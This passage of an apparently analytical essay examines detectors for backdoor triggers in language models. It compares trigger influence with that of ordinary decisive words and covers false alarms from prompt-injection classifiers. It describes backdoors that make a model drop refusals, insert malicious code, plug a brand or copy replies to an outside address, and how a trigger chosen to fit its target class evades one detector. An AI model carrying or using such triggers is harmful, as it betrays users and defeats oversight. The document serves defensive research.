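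The detector flagged a smaller share of harmful requests with the trigger than without it. The model refuses most harmful requests that lack the trigger, but masking "bomb" in "Explain how to build a bomb" removes the reason to refuse. An ordinary noun can therefore switch the model between refusal and compliance, much as the trigger does.

The rarer triggers are strong, typically with an influence of at least 2.4 nats. But the threshold that let through 95% of clean prompts also let through more than half of the triggered ones, so roughly one clean prompt in 20 must contain an ordinary word with an influence of about 2.4 nats or more. The clean prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

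Another of their measurements seems to contradict this, but they made it on triggered prompts. When they followed three poisoned models through the steps of writing an answer, the strongest ordinary word never exceeded 1.2 nats. While a trigger controls the output, the rest of the prompt matters less, so the other words score lower than they would in a clean prompt. The 1.2 nats figure is therefore weak evidence about the influence of "not" when no trigger is present.

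### Why an effective trigger can have little influence

Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026) designed the four "sudo" attacks in *BadDLM*. For the brand attack, they trained LLaDA to mention Nike whenever a shopping request contained the trigger. The original model mentioned Nike in 2.7% of test replies and the tampered model in 91.2%. The tampered model's replies are still mostly ordinary shopping advice.

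Suppose the brand could appear at any of 20 positions in a reply. With the trigger, each position has a 5% probability of containing "Nike", and without it the probability is 0.1%. The expected number of mentions rises from 0.02 to 1. Counting all other words at a position as one alternative, the KL divergence there is

0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.001) + 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.999) ≈ 0.15 nats

UNMASK averages the five largest divergences, so the trigger's influence is also 0.15 nats. Masking "shoes" in "Recommend running shoes for a beginner" could change the whole reply and would easily score higher.

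A malicious command scores much higher because its wording is fixed and it tends to appear in a predictable place. If the trigger raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.99 at five positions, the influence is about 4.5 nats. In a code backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, the median influence was 4.44.

A trigger's influence depends on how often the attack works, how much of the answer it changes, and how predictable the new text is. When Wang and colleagues tried to train the code backdoor to have less influence, its success rate fell from 82% to 6%. The Nike backdoor had very little influence but still succeeded in 96% of their tests. A trigger can therefore be reliable without dominating the output if the user's request still determines most of the answer.

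The other definition of influence, which holds the response fixed, is more sensitive in this case. If a reply contains "Nike" at one position, removing the trigger lowers that token's log-probability by log 50, or about 3.9 nats. But dividing by the length of a 128-token reply reduces the drop to 0.03 nats per token.

### Ordinary words that outrank the trigger

A defender can also look for triggers before anyone uses them, by adding candidate words to many inputs and checking which ones change the model's decisions most. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CSO-LLM* on two versions of a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They had poisoned one version so that adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative review always made the model call it positive.

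They added each of about 30,000 tokens to reviews of one class and computed the average probability of the correct class minus that of the other class. A score of 1 means that the model remains certain of the correct answer, and −1 means that it becomes certain of the wrong one. These were the strongest single words:

| Model | Towards "positive" | Towards "negative" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | "Effective", 0.241 | "bland", 0.064 | 0.177 |
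| Unpoisoned | "loves", 0.306 | "awful", 0.084 | 0.222 |

A detector of this kind looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. The poisoned model had the strongest word, but only by a small margin, and the gap between the classes was larger in the unpoisoned model. A threshold low enough to flag the poisoned model would flag the unpoisoned one too. The detector would also identify the wrong target class, because the attack pushes reviews towards "positive" and the strongest word pushes them towards "negative".

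The word "seriously" scored 0.798 and ranked 830th. It ranked low partly because it is only one word of a longer trigger, but the full phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-word phrases. In the unpoisoned model, the best three-word phrase scored −0.997, so ordinary words can reverse its decisions almost completely. Li and colleagues then tested influence alone as a detector on two classification tasks, each with ten clean models and several sets of ten poisoned ones. The detector flagged every clean model and never identified a poisoned model's true target.

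The usual remedy is to exclude words that naturally belong to a class. In an earlier paper, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review towards "positive" because of what it means. They measured how strongly an untampered model associated each token with each class. Excluding tokens with a probability of at least 0.8 for "positive" removed 3,088 tokens, and lowering the cutoff to 0.65 removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. Excluding words this way can also remove the trigger. The poisoned model in the later study gave "seriously" by itself a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive.

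*CSO-LLM* replaces the list with a penalty. It measures how a candidate word changes the model's internal activations and penalises changes in the direction from typical negative reviews to typical positive ones. "Effective" changes the activations in that direction, so it fell from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" produces the same answer through different changes to the activations, and it rose from 830th to second. With the penalty, the method that searches over actual words identified at least nine of every ten poisoned models and wrongly flagged at most one of ten clean ones.

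An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that belongs to the target class. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent", their method detected none of the ten poisoned models. But the attack also became less precise. Twenty other words of praise, such as "outstanding", flipped negative reviews to positive with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously".

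These experiments cover classifiers with a few possible answers, where it makes sense to list the words that belong to each class. Such a list would be almost impossible to write for a chat model, because nearly any word is decisive in some prompt.

### Tasks in which a small change should matter

Correct answers depend on single words more in some tasks than in others. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measure this using sensitivity, a concept from the theory of Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into one of two outputs. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own. A function that checks whether the number of ones is even has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the output.

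For language, they replace a group of words with alternatives that a language model finds plausible in that place. They then calculate the variance of the answer on a scale from −1 to 1. Block sensitivity is the largest total variance obtainable by dividing the text into separate groups:

block sensitivity = max over divisions P₁, …, Pₖ of Σ Var(answer when only Pᵢ changes)

No group can contribute more than 1, so a total of 3 requires at least three places where a plausible change can alter the answer. The review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93. Each adjective is easy to replace with another positive one, and the others keep the review positive anyway. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, partly because replacing "funny" with "bleak" makes it negative.

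Across 15 tasks, Hahn and colleagues found low sensitivity for sentiment and other simple classification tasks. Sensitivity was highest for deciding whether one text follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and what a pronoun refers to. These high values could have come from an unstable model, so the researchers asked people to label a sample of the altered texts. The difference between sentiment and inference remained, so it comes largely from the tasks themselves.

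Researchers often test trigger detectors, including UniGuardian, on film reviews. A model's answer on a clean review rarely depends on a single word, so triggers look more unusual there than they would among harder questions.

A fairer benign comparison would use prompts with a known decisive word. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a suitable source, contrast sets, in which experts change an example slightly so that the correct answer changes. It calls adversarial examples almost the opposite, because they change the model's decision while the correct answer stays the same. A leave-one-out score does not distinguish between adding "not", which usually creates a contrast pair, and adding "sudo" to a tampered model's prompt, which creates an adversarial example.

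*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) recommends similar tests for programming problems, such as swapping a unit or reversing a quantifier, with the model's answer graded against the changed problem. It also calls for training models to reread the problem instead of recalling a template. Recalling a template gives the changed word too little influence.

A model's average accuracy can hide the influence of such edits. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found that edits to logic questions barely changed most models' accuracy but still reversed some individual predictions. This happened even with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a difficult set of questions, though its answers on an easier set were very stable.

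### How much influence "not" has in practice

A competent model should give "not" a large influence, but models differ in how well they follow it. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters repeated their original answer after a negation 61%, 53% and 37% of the time. Across the six open models they tested, a model also repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident of it.

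Explicit prohibitions show a similar pattern. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told models not to use a particular word, for example by asking for the capital of France while forbidding "Paris". Models broke the rule in 5% of cases when the word's probability without the prohibition was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. When models broke the rule, the prohibition had reduced the word's probability much less than when they followed it, or not at all.

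Prohibitions can also have a large influence, even on a small model. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma-3-4b produced acceptable descriptions 34.0% of the time without the list of forbidden words and 98.5% of the time when given the list in advance.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals such as "They should not override the refusal". On average, four small models agreed with 24% of the positive proposals and disagreed with 77% of the negated ones, which is the source of the 77% endorsement rate mentioned earlier. They therefore agreed with about 23% of the negated proposals, so adding "not" barely changed the overall agreement rate, though individual answers may have changed in both directions.

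Elkins and Chun warn that their agree-or-disagree measure overstates endorsement, because disagreeing with a prohibition doesn't necessarily mean supporting the action. They tested moral opinions, not orders to an assistant. Commercial models were mostly more stable, but agreement among all the models fell from 73% on the positive proposals to 59% on the negated ones.

The form of a negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found very different accuracy for the same negation written with "not" and with a prefix such as "un-". The negations in two prompts with the same meaning could therefore have very different influence scores.

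When a model wrongly ignores "not", removing the word barely changes its output, so a leave-one-out detector raises no alarm. Suppose a model deletes the backups with probability 0.80 when the prompt says "Do not delete the backups" and 0.85 when "not" is missing. The KL divergence is about 0.009 nats, compared with 1.15 nats in the earlier example of a model that usually obeyed. Zhou and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on negated questions by switching off the late attention components that promote the shortcut.

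A word like "not" can score low because the model fails to follow it. The test hasn't missed a trigger in that case, because nobody planted one, but low scores are still a poor sign of safety. This also complicates upgrades. If a new model follows negations better, the scores of "not" will rise, and a threshold calibrated on the old model may produce more false alarms.

### When a name should change the answer

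What effect a name should have depends on the task. "Priya" should determine who receives the contract, but replacing "Priya" with "Tom" at the top of a CV shouldn't change the candidate's score.

A legitimate name can have as much influence as a trigger. Suppose masking "Priya" lowers the probability of her name in an email's greeting from 0.99 to 0.001. The divergence at that position is about 6.8 nats, which falls to 1.4 when UNMASK averages it with four positions that hardly change. If her name also appears in the recipient field, the average is 2.7 nats, which is far more than in the Nike example and comparable to the rarer triggers.

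Hahn and colleagues give an example in which a name matters because it appears twice. One text says that Steve Jobs clashed with other Apple executives and resigned from the company, and the question is whether it implies that "Steve Jobs worked for Apple." Replacing his name with "Chris Cook" in only the first text makes the inference fail. Replacing it in both places should leave the answer unchanged, because the reasoning doesn't depend on who the person is.

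This suggests a more specific test for names than deletion. A detector could replace a name everywhere in the prompt, generate a new answer, and then put the original name back in that answer. If the prompt asks for an email to Priya, the detector could change her name to Tom, then change Tom back to Priya in the new email, which should be nearly the same as the original. A name that triggers a prepared political message would fail the test. So would a question about when Steve Jobs was born, because a good answer uses facts about him.

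When a name changes an answer that it shouldn't affect, the model has a fault, but not necessarily a backdoor. Suppose a coding model writes less secure programs whenever a request mentions a particular region. Someone may have planted this association, or the model may have learned it by accident. Replacing the region's name would reveal the same effect in either case.

### How far the two ranges overlap

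An AUROC describes the overlap between triggered and clean scores as a whole, but a detector that allows few false positives depends on the highest clean scores. If both groups of scores followed normal curves with equal spread, the AUROC would determine the detection rate at 5% false positives:

detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Applying the formula to Wang and colleagues' influence-only results gives this comparison.

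| Attack | Detection rate from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 98% | 96% |
| Toxic reply | 65% | 67% |
| Brand name | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful request | 21% | 2% |
| Fixed sentence | 44–57% | 35–46% |

The formula fits malicious code, toxic replies and brand names well. It overestimates detection for harmful requests and, less severely, for fixed sentences. The fixed-sentence figures are averages over eight backdoors, so that comparison is only approximate. The most likely reason for the overestimates is that a minority of clean prompts contain a word with far more influence than usual. These prompts barely affect the AUROC but raise the threshold.

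Triggers are therefore clearly more influential than ordinary words when they insert fixed malicious code, and usually so when they change the tone of a whole reply or replace it with a fixed sentence. When a trigger reverses a refusal, ordinary words that control the same decision can have comparable influence. When a trigger adds only a brand name, it is usually weaker than the strongest ordinary word. Prompts chosen because one word decides the answer would add more high clean scores, so even the 96% for malicious code is probably too optimistic for such prompts.

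## How often do benign prompts full of instructions raise false alarms?

A company's system prompt may contain thirty instructions about what an assistant should do or never do in particular situations. A single word in any of them could decide the answer, so such prompts should be hard for an influence detector. Nearly all the evidence on false alarms, however, comes from text classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples to recognise attacks and don't run the model they protect. A text classifier may flag "ignore" because attackers often use that word, whereas an influence detector flags it only if removing it changes the model's answer. The false-positive rate of one kind of detector is therefore a poor guide to that of the other.

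### Text classifiers and words that attackers use

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a widely used test of these mistakes called NotInject. It consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" They made it in four steps:

1. They compared word frequencies in a collection of attacks and a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
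2. GPT-4o-mini removed words that didn't seem typical of attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. This left 113 words.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. GPT-4o-mini and then human reviewers checked that none of the prompts contained an attack.

These were the results in 2024. The last column gives the share of real attacks that each detector found in two other collections.

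| Detector | False positives, one word | Two words | Three words | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the prompt | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything, including nearly every attack, while Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most attacks. For the detectors between these extremes, false positives rose with the number of suspicious words in the prompt. Part of that rise may be due to topic, since only 16 of the prompts with one suspicious word are about technical subjects, compared with 41 of those with three.

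To train PIGuard, Li and Liu trained an ordinary classifier, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with these prompts included. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. With 2,000 such prompts, the false-positive rate fell to 7.4%, but the detection rate dropped to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same benchmarks they report, so their results may be slightly optimistic.

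Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Safety Reconstructed*. Granite Guardian was the worst, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.8% (2 of 113 prompts) with one suspicious word to 10.6% (12 of 113) with three. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts, though the true rate for prompts of this kind could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. It compares how well a masked diffusion model can reconstruct the prompt under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", so every word contributes to the verdict. These guards look for harmful content in general, not prompt injection in particular, so it's not surprising that the word "ignore" triggers fewer false alarms.

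Combining detectors can bring false alarms back. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding a detector to an existing set raised the number of false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13.

### Harmless prompts that give instructions

NotInject selects words that are common in attacks, but these words don't necessarily decide the answer. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used prompts that were closer to instruction-heavy ones. They took questions from six kinds of application, such as travel and stock trading, and had GPT-4o add a harmless instruction introduced by words from NotInject. In one prompt, the user asks for flights to Los Angeles, then rules out layovers and requests environmentally friendly options.

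ProtectAIv2 flagged between 27% and 82% of these benign prompts, depending on the application, while GPT-4o flagged between 3% and 13%. InjecGuard flagged more than 98% in five of the six applications, but it also missed more than 98% of the attacks in those five. A classifier that gets almost every answer wrong has usually learned to tell the two classes apart, so reversed labels are a likely explanation, and these figures are weak evidence against InjecGuard.

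Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own classifiers for three of the applications, using prompts they generated in the same way. The classifiers flagged at most about 2% of the harmless prompts and missed almost no attacks. But they flagged 21% of the prompts in NotInject, while PIGuard flagged 12.7%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar failure to generalise with harmless prompts about security. One of their classifiers had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet flagged about a third of 872 such prompts from public collections. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts written to the researchers' own guidelines, but most of those on the public prompts remained. No threshold gave any of the three classifiers they trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public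 prompts.

Some false alarms come from how researchers define an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many detectors treat any instruction in a user's message or a tool's output as malicious. If a writing assistant calls a grammar tool, the tool may return "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction but helps with the user's task. The paper's detector therefore distinguishes instructions that conflict with the intended task, instructions that agree with it, and text without relevant instructions. Common benchmarks leave out instructions that agree with the task, so a detector can score well while flagging every instruction.

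### What tests of influence detectors have covered

No published study seems to have run a leave-one-out or masking detector on NotInject, real system prompts or an instruction-following benchmark. The closest work is LLaDA-Guard, which can mask one word at a time, but Lek and colleagues use this to find the words that made a prompt look unsafe to the guard, not to measure how much they affect an assistant's answer. The reconstructed CausalArmor often raised alarms on benign decisions, but the sample was small and the alarms concerned text returned by tools.

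UNMASK has the most careful false-positive checks. Wang and colleagues measured rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on unpoisoned models, with 50 test prompts in each setting. These rates are close to the 5.9% expected from setting the threshold at the third-highest of 50 scores. A new prompt from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top three, so the expected rate is 3/51. The measured rates confirm that the calibration works as intended, but any other continuous score, even a random one, would have the same expected rate.

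The 5.9% is also an average over possible sets of 50 prompts. For a single set, the true false-positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 1.3% and 13.7%. A company that calibrates once could easily end up with twice the rate it wanted.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts raise more false alarms, as one would expect when a prompt's score is the highest of its words' scores. They used 500 clean coding prompts of 24 to 128 tokens. They set the threshold on half and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 30 random splits.

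| Prompt length in tokens | False positives, one threshold | False positives, a threshold for each length group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| 51–60 | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| 61–72 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| 73–85 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Over 85 | 5.4% | 4.5% |

With one threshold, the shortest prompts had the fewest false alarms, but false alarms did not rise steadily with length after that. This is mildly reassuring about longer prompts. But system prompts can be many times longer than 128 tokens, and a long coding request may contain fewer conditions and prohibitions than a short set of rules.

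### What a threshold promises

The 3/51 calculation holds only if new prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts. If the threshold comes from everyday requests and the new prompts are full of conditions and prohibitions, the calculation no longer limits the false-positive rate, which could be 1% or 100%.

Suppose a shop's system prompt contains the rule "Begin your reply with the code word heron", and the detector scores the system prompt along with each customer's message. If "heron" had the invented UNMASK score of 1.5 nats from earlier, it would exceed every calibrated threshold. Because the rule is in every conversation, the detector would flag every conversation.

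The shop could recalibrate on its own traffic, which would move the threshold above 1.5. It would then stop flagging "heron" but would also miss weaker triggers. Judging by the median scores of the "sudo" triggers on LLaDA, the new threshold would still catch most of the malicious code but miss most of the reversed refusals and brand names. Whatever the exact numbers, when legitimate words score highly, calibration can reduce false alarms only by missing more attacks.

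Separate thresholds for different kinds of prompt would help, as they did for the length groups. But the detector would then have to identify instruction-heavy prompts, and an attacker could get the more lenient threshold by adding a few harmless prohibitions.

Achieving a low false-positive rate also requires many clean prompts for calibration. If the threshold is the highest score among 50 clean prompts, the expected false-positive rate is still 1/51, or about 2%. Reaching 0.1% by this method requires 999 clean prompts, and reaching 0.01% requires 9,999.

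### How many alarms are real

Most prompts contain no attack, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If π is the share of prompts that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the detector catches 99.3% of triggers, which is UNMASK's average detection rate. In a million prompts, it would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 49,995 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

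| False-positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 504 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

For half of the alarms to be real, dπ must equal f(1 − π), which gives f = 0.993 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.01%. That is 1/500 of the 5% false-alarm rate at which Wang and colleagues report their results. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they keep the detection rate at 99.3% while the threshold rises. Wang and colleagues used 100 clean prompts in each of their main comparisons, too few to show how many triggers UNMASK would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

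The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. If one prompt in 100 contained a trigger, about one alarm in six would be real, even with a 5% false positive rate. If nobody has planted a backdoor in the model, none of the alarms are real.

A defender can learn more by comparing many alarms than by examining one. Alarms from a single backdoor should repeatedly flag the same word, while many false alarms will be spread over thousands of ordinary words. If 99 alarms in a million prompts all flag "sudo", the word deserves investigation. A company's approved code word would produce the same pattern, but someone would need to check it only once.

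### Blocking, cleaning or asking

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds, and blocking does the most harm per mistake. As Shire and Kim note, a blocked prompt never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's own mistaken refusal by rephrasing. In the example with 5% false positives, the service loses about 503 legitimate requests for every attack it stops, so blocking is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 503 times as much harm as a lost request. That may be true for an agent that can delete files, but probably not for one that recommends shoes.

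Blocking a single action is less drastic than blocking the whole prompt, but it still reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. He, Zhu and colleagues varied how many kinds of rewriting AttriGuard applies to untrusted text before it checks whether the agent would still make the same tool call. With one kind, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks when there was no attack, but 12.2% of attacks succeeded. With two, it completed 70.6% and no attacks succeeded. Adding a third reduced completed tasks to 67.7% with no further gain in security.

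A false alarm does less harm when the cleaner preserves what the task needs, which helps explain how CausalArmor completes most benign tasks despite frequent alarms. Ahad and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds per alarm for cleaning text from tools. At that rate, 49,995 false alarms across a million prompts would add about 33 hours of waiting. In a user's own prompt, however, the obvious way to clean is to delete the suspicious word, and deleting a word like "not" is worse than blocking the request.

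Asking users whether they meant a flagged word works well for negations and names, since the person who wrote "Do not delete the backups" knows the answer. It works less well for a trigger that the user copied from a website without knowing what it does, and it isn't possible when an agent runs unattended. None of the detector studies discussed here measured how users respond to these questions. At a 5% false-positive rate, someone who sends 40 prompts a day would get about two unnecessary questions a day and a justified one about every 250 days. Most people would probably start approving everything long before a justified question appeared. At a 0.01% false-positive rate, unnecessary questions would be as rare as justified ones.

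### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare legitimate decisive words with a planted trigger in prompts that are otherwise as similar as possible. The table shows one set of matched prompts for an assistant that answers customers' messages.

| Version | Prompt | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reply to the customer and offer a refund. | Offers a refund |
| Negation | Reply to the customer and do not offer a refund. | Replies without offering one |
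| Name | Reply to Priya and offer a refund. | Writes to Priya, not to another customer |
| Code word | heron Reply to the customer and offer a refund. | Also copies the reply to a manager, as the company trained it to |
| Trigger | sudo Reply to the customer and offer a refund. | Ignores "sudo", although an attacker trained it to copy the reply to an outside address |

Each version should appear both alone and inside a longer prompt with about ten unrelated conditions, exceptions and prohibitions. Some of these added instructions should agree with the system prompt, and others should conflict with it without being attacks. Jia and colleagues built their benchmark similarly, with user messages that repeat or oppose constraints from the system prompt.

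The prompts need careful matching because detectors can rely on accidental differences between them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the standard evaluation, text length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model. Probes trained in the usual way flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to between 3% and 16% in applications covered during training. The missing experiment should therefore include a baseline that uses only length and position, and its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

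"Heron" and "sudo" should also swap roles in half of the models, with the same number of training examples for each word. The two words then differ only in who approved the effect, so a detector should flag the approved code word about as often as it catches the trigger. Results are harder to predict for negations, names, and code words that the user defines in the prompt.

Researchers should score every prompt with plain leave-one-out influence, UniGuardian, UNMASK, and ONION, which serves as a comparison because it does not measure influence. Running all four on a masked diffusion model would allow a direct comparison, although UniGuardian would need adapting. Researchers should set each threshold on everyday prompts, apply it unchanged to the matched prompts, and then repeat the test with a threshold set on instruction-heavy prompts. They should also record whether the model obeyed each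 negation, since a "not" that the model ignores has a low influence score.

The experiment needs far more prompts than earlier tests used. For a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the required numbers for each benign version are:

- **To show that the rate is below 0.1%:** about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms, at 95% confidence.
- **To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points:** 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005², or about 15,400 prompts.
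- **To tell 0.1% from 0.2%:** about 23,500 prompts for each rate, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Setting the threshold takes a large sample of clean prompts too. A threshold at the tenth-highest of 10,000 clean scores gives an expected false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate will typically differ from 0.1% by about a third of that value. Fewer triggered prompts are needed, since 1,000 are enough to measure any detection rate to within about three percentage points.

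These numbers apply only if the prompts are independent. If a language model writes ten paraphrases of each request, and a detector tends to flag all ten or none, the ten paraphrases provide little more information than one. The experiment would therefore need thousands of different requests.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. The negation, name and code-word versions would have 15,400 prompts each, or 46,200 benign prompts in total. In Wang and colleagues' timings for LLaDA, UNMASK took 0.57 seconds per prompt when prompts averaged 28 tokens and 0.95 seconds when they averaged 67. At those speeds, one H200 graphics processor could score the whole benign set in 7 to 12 hours.
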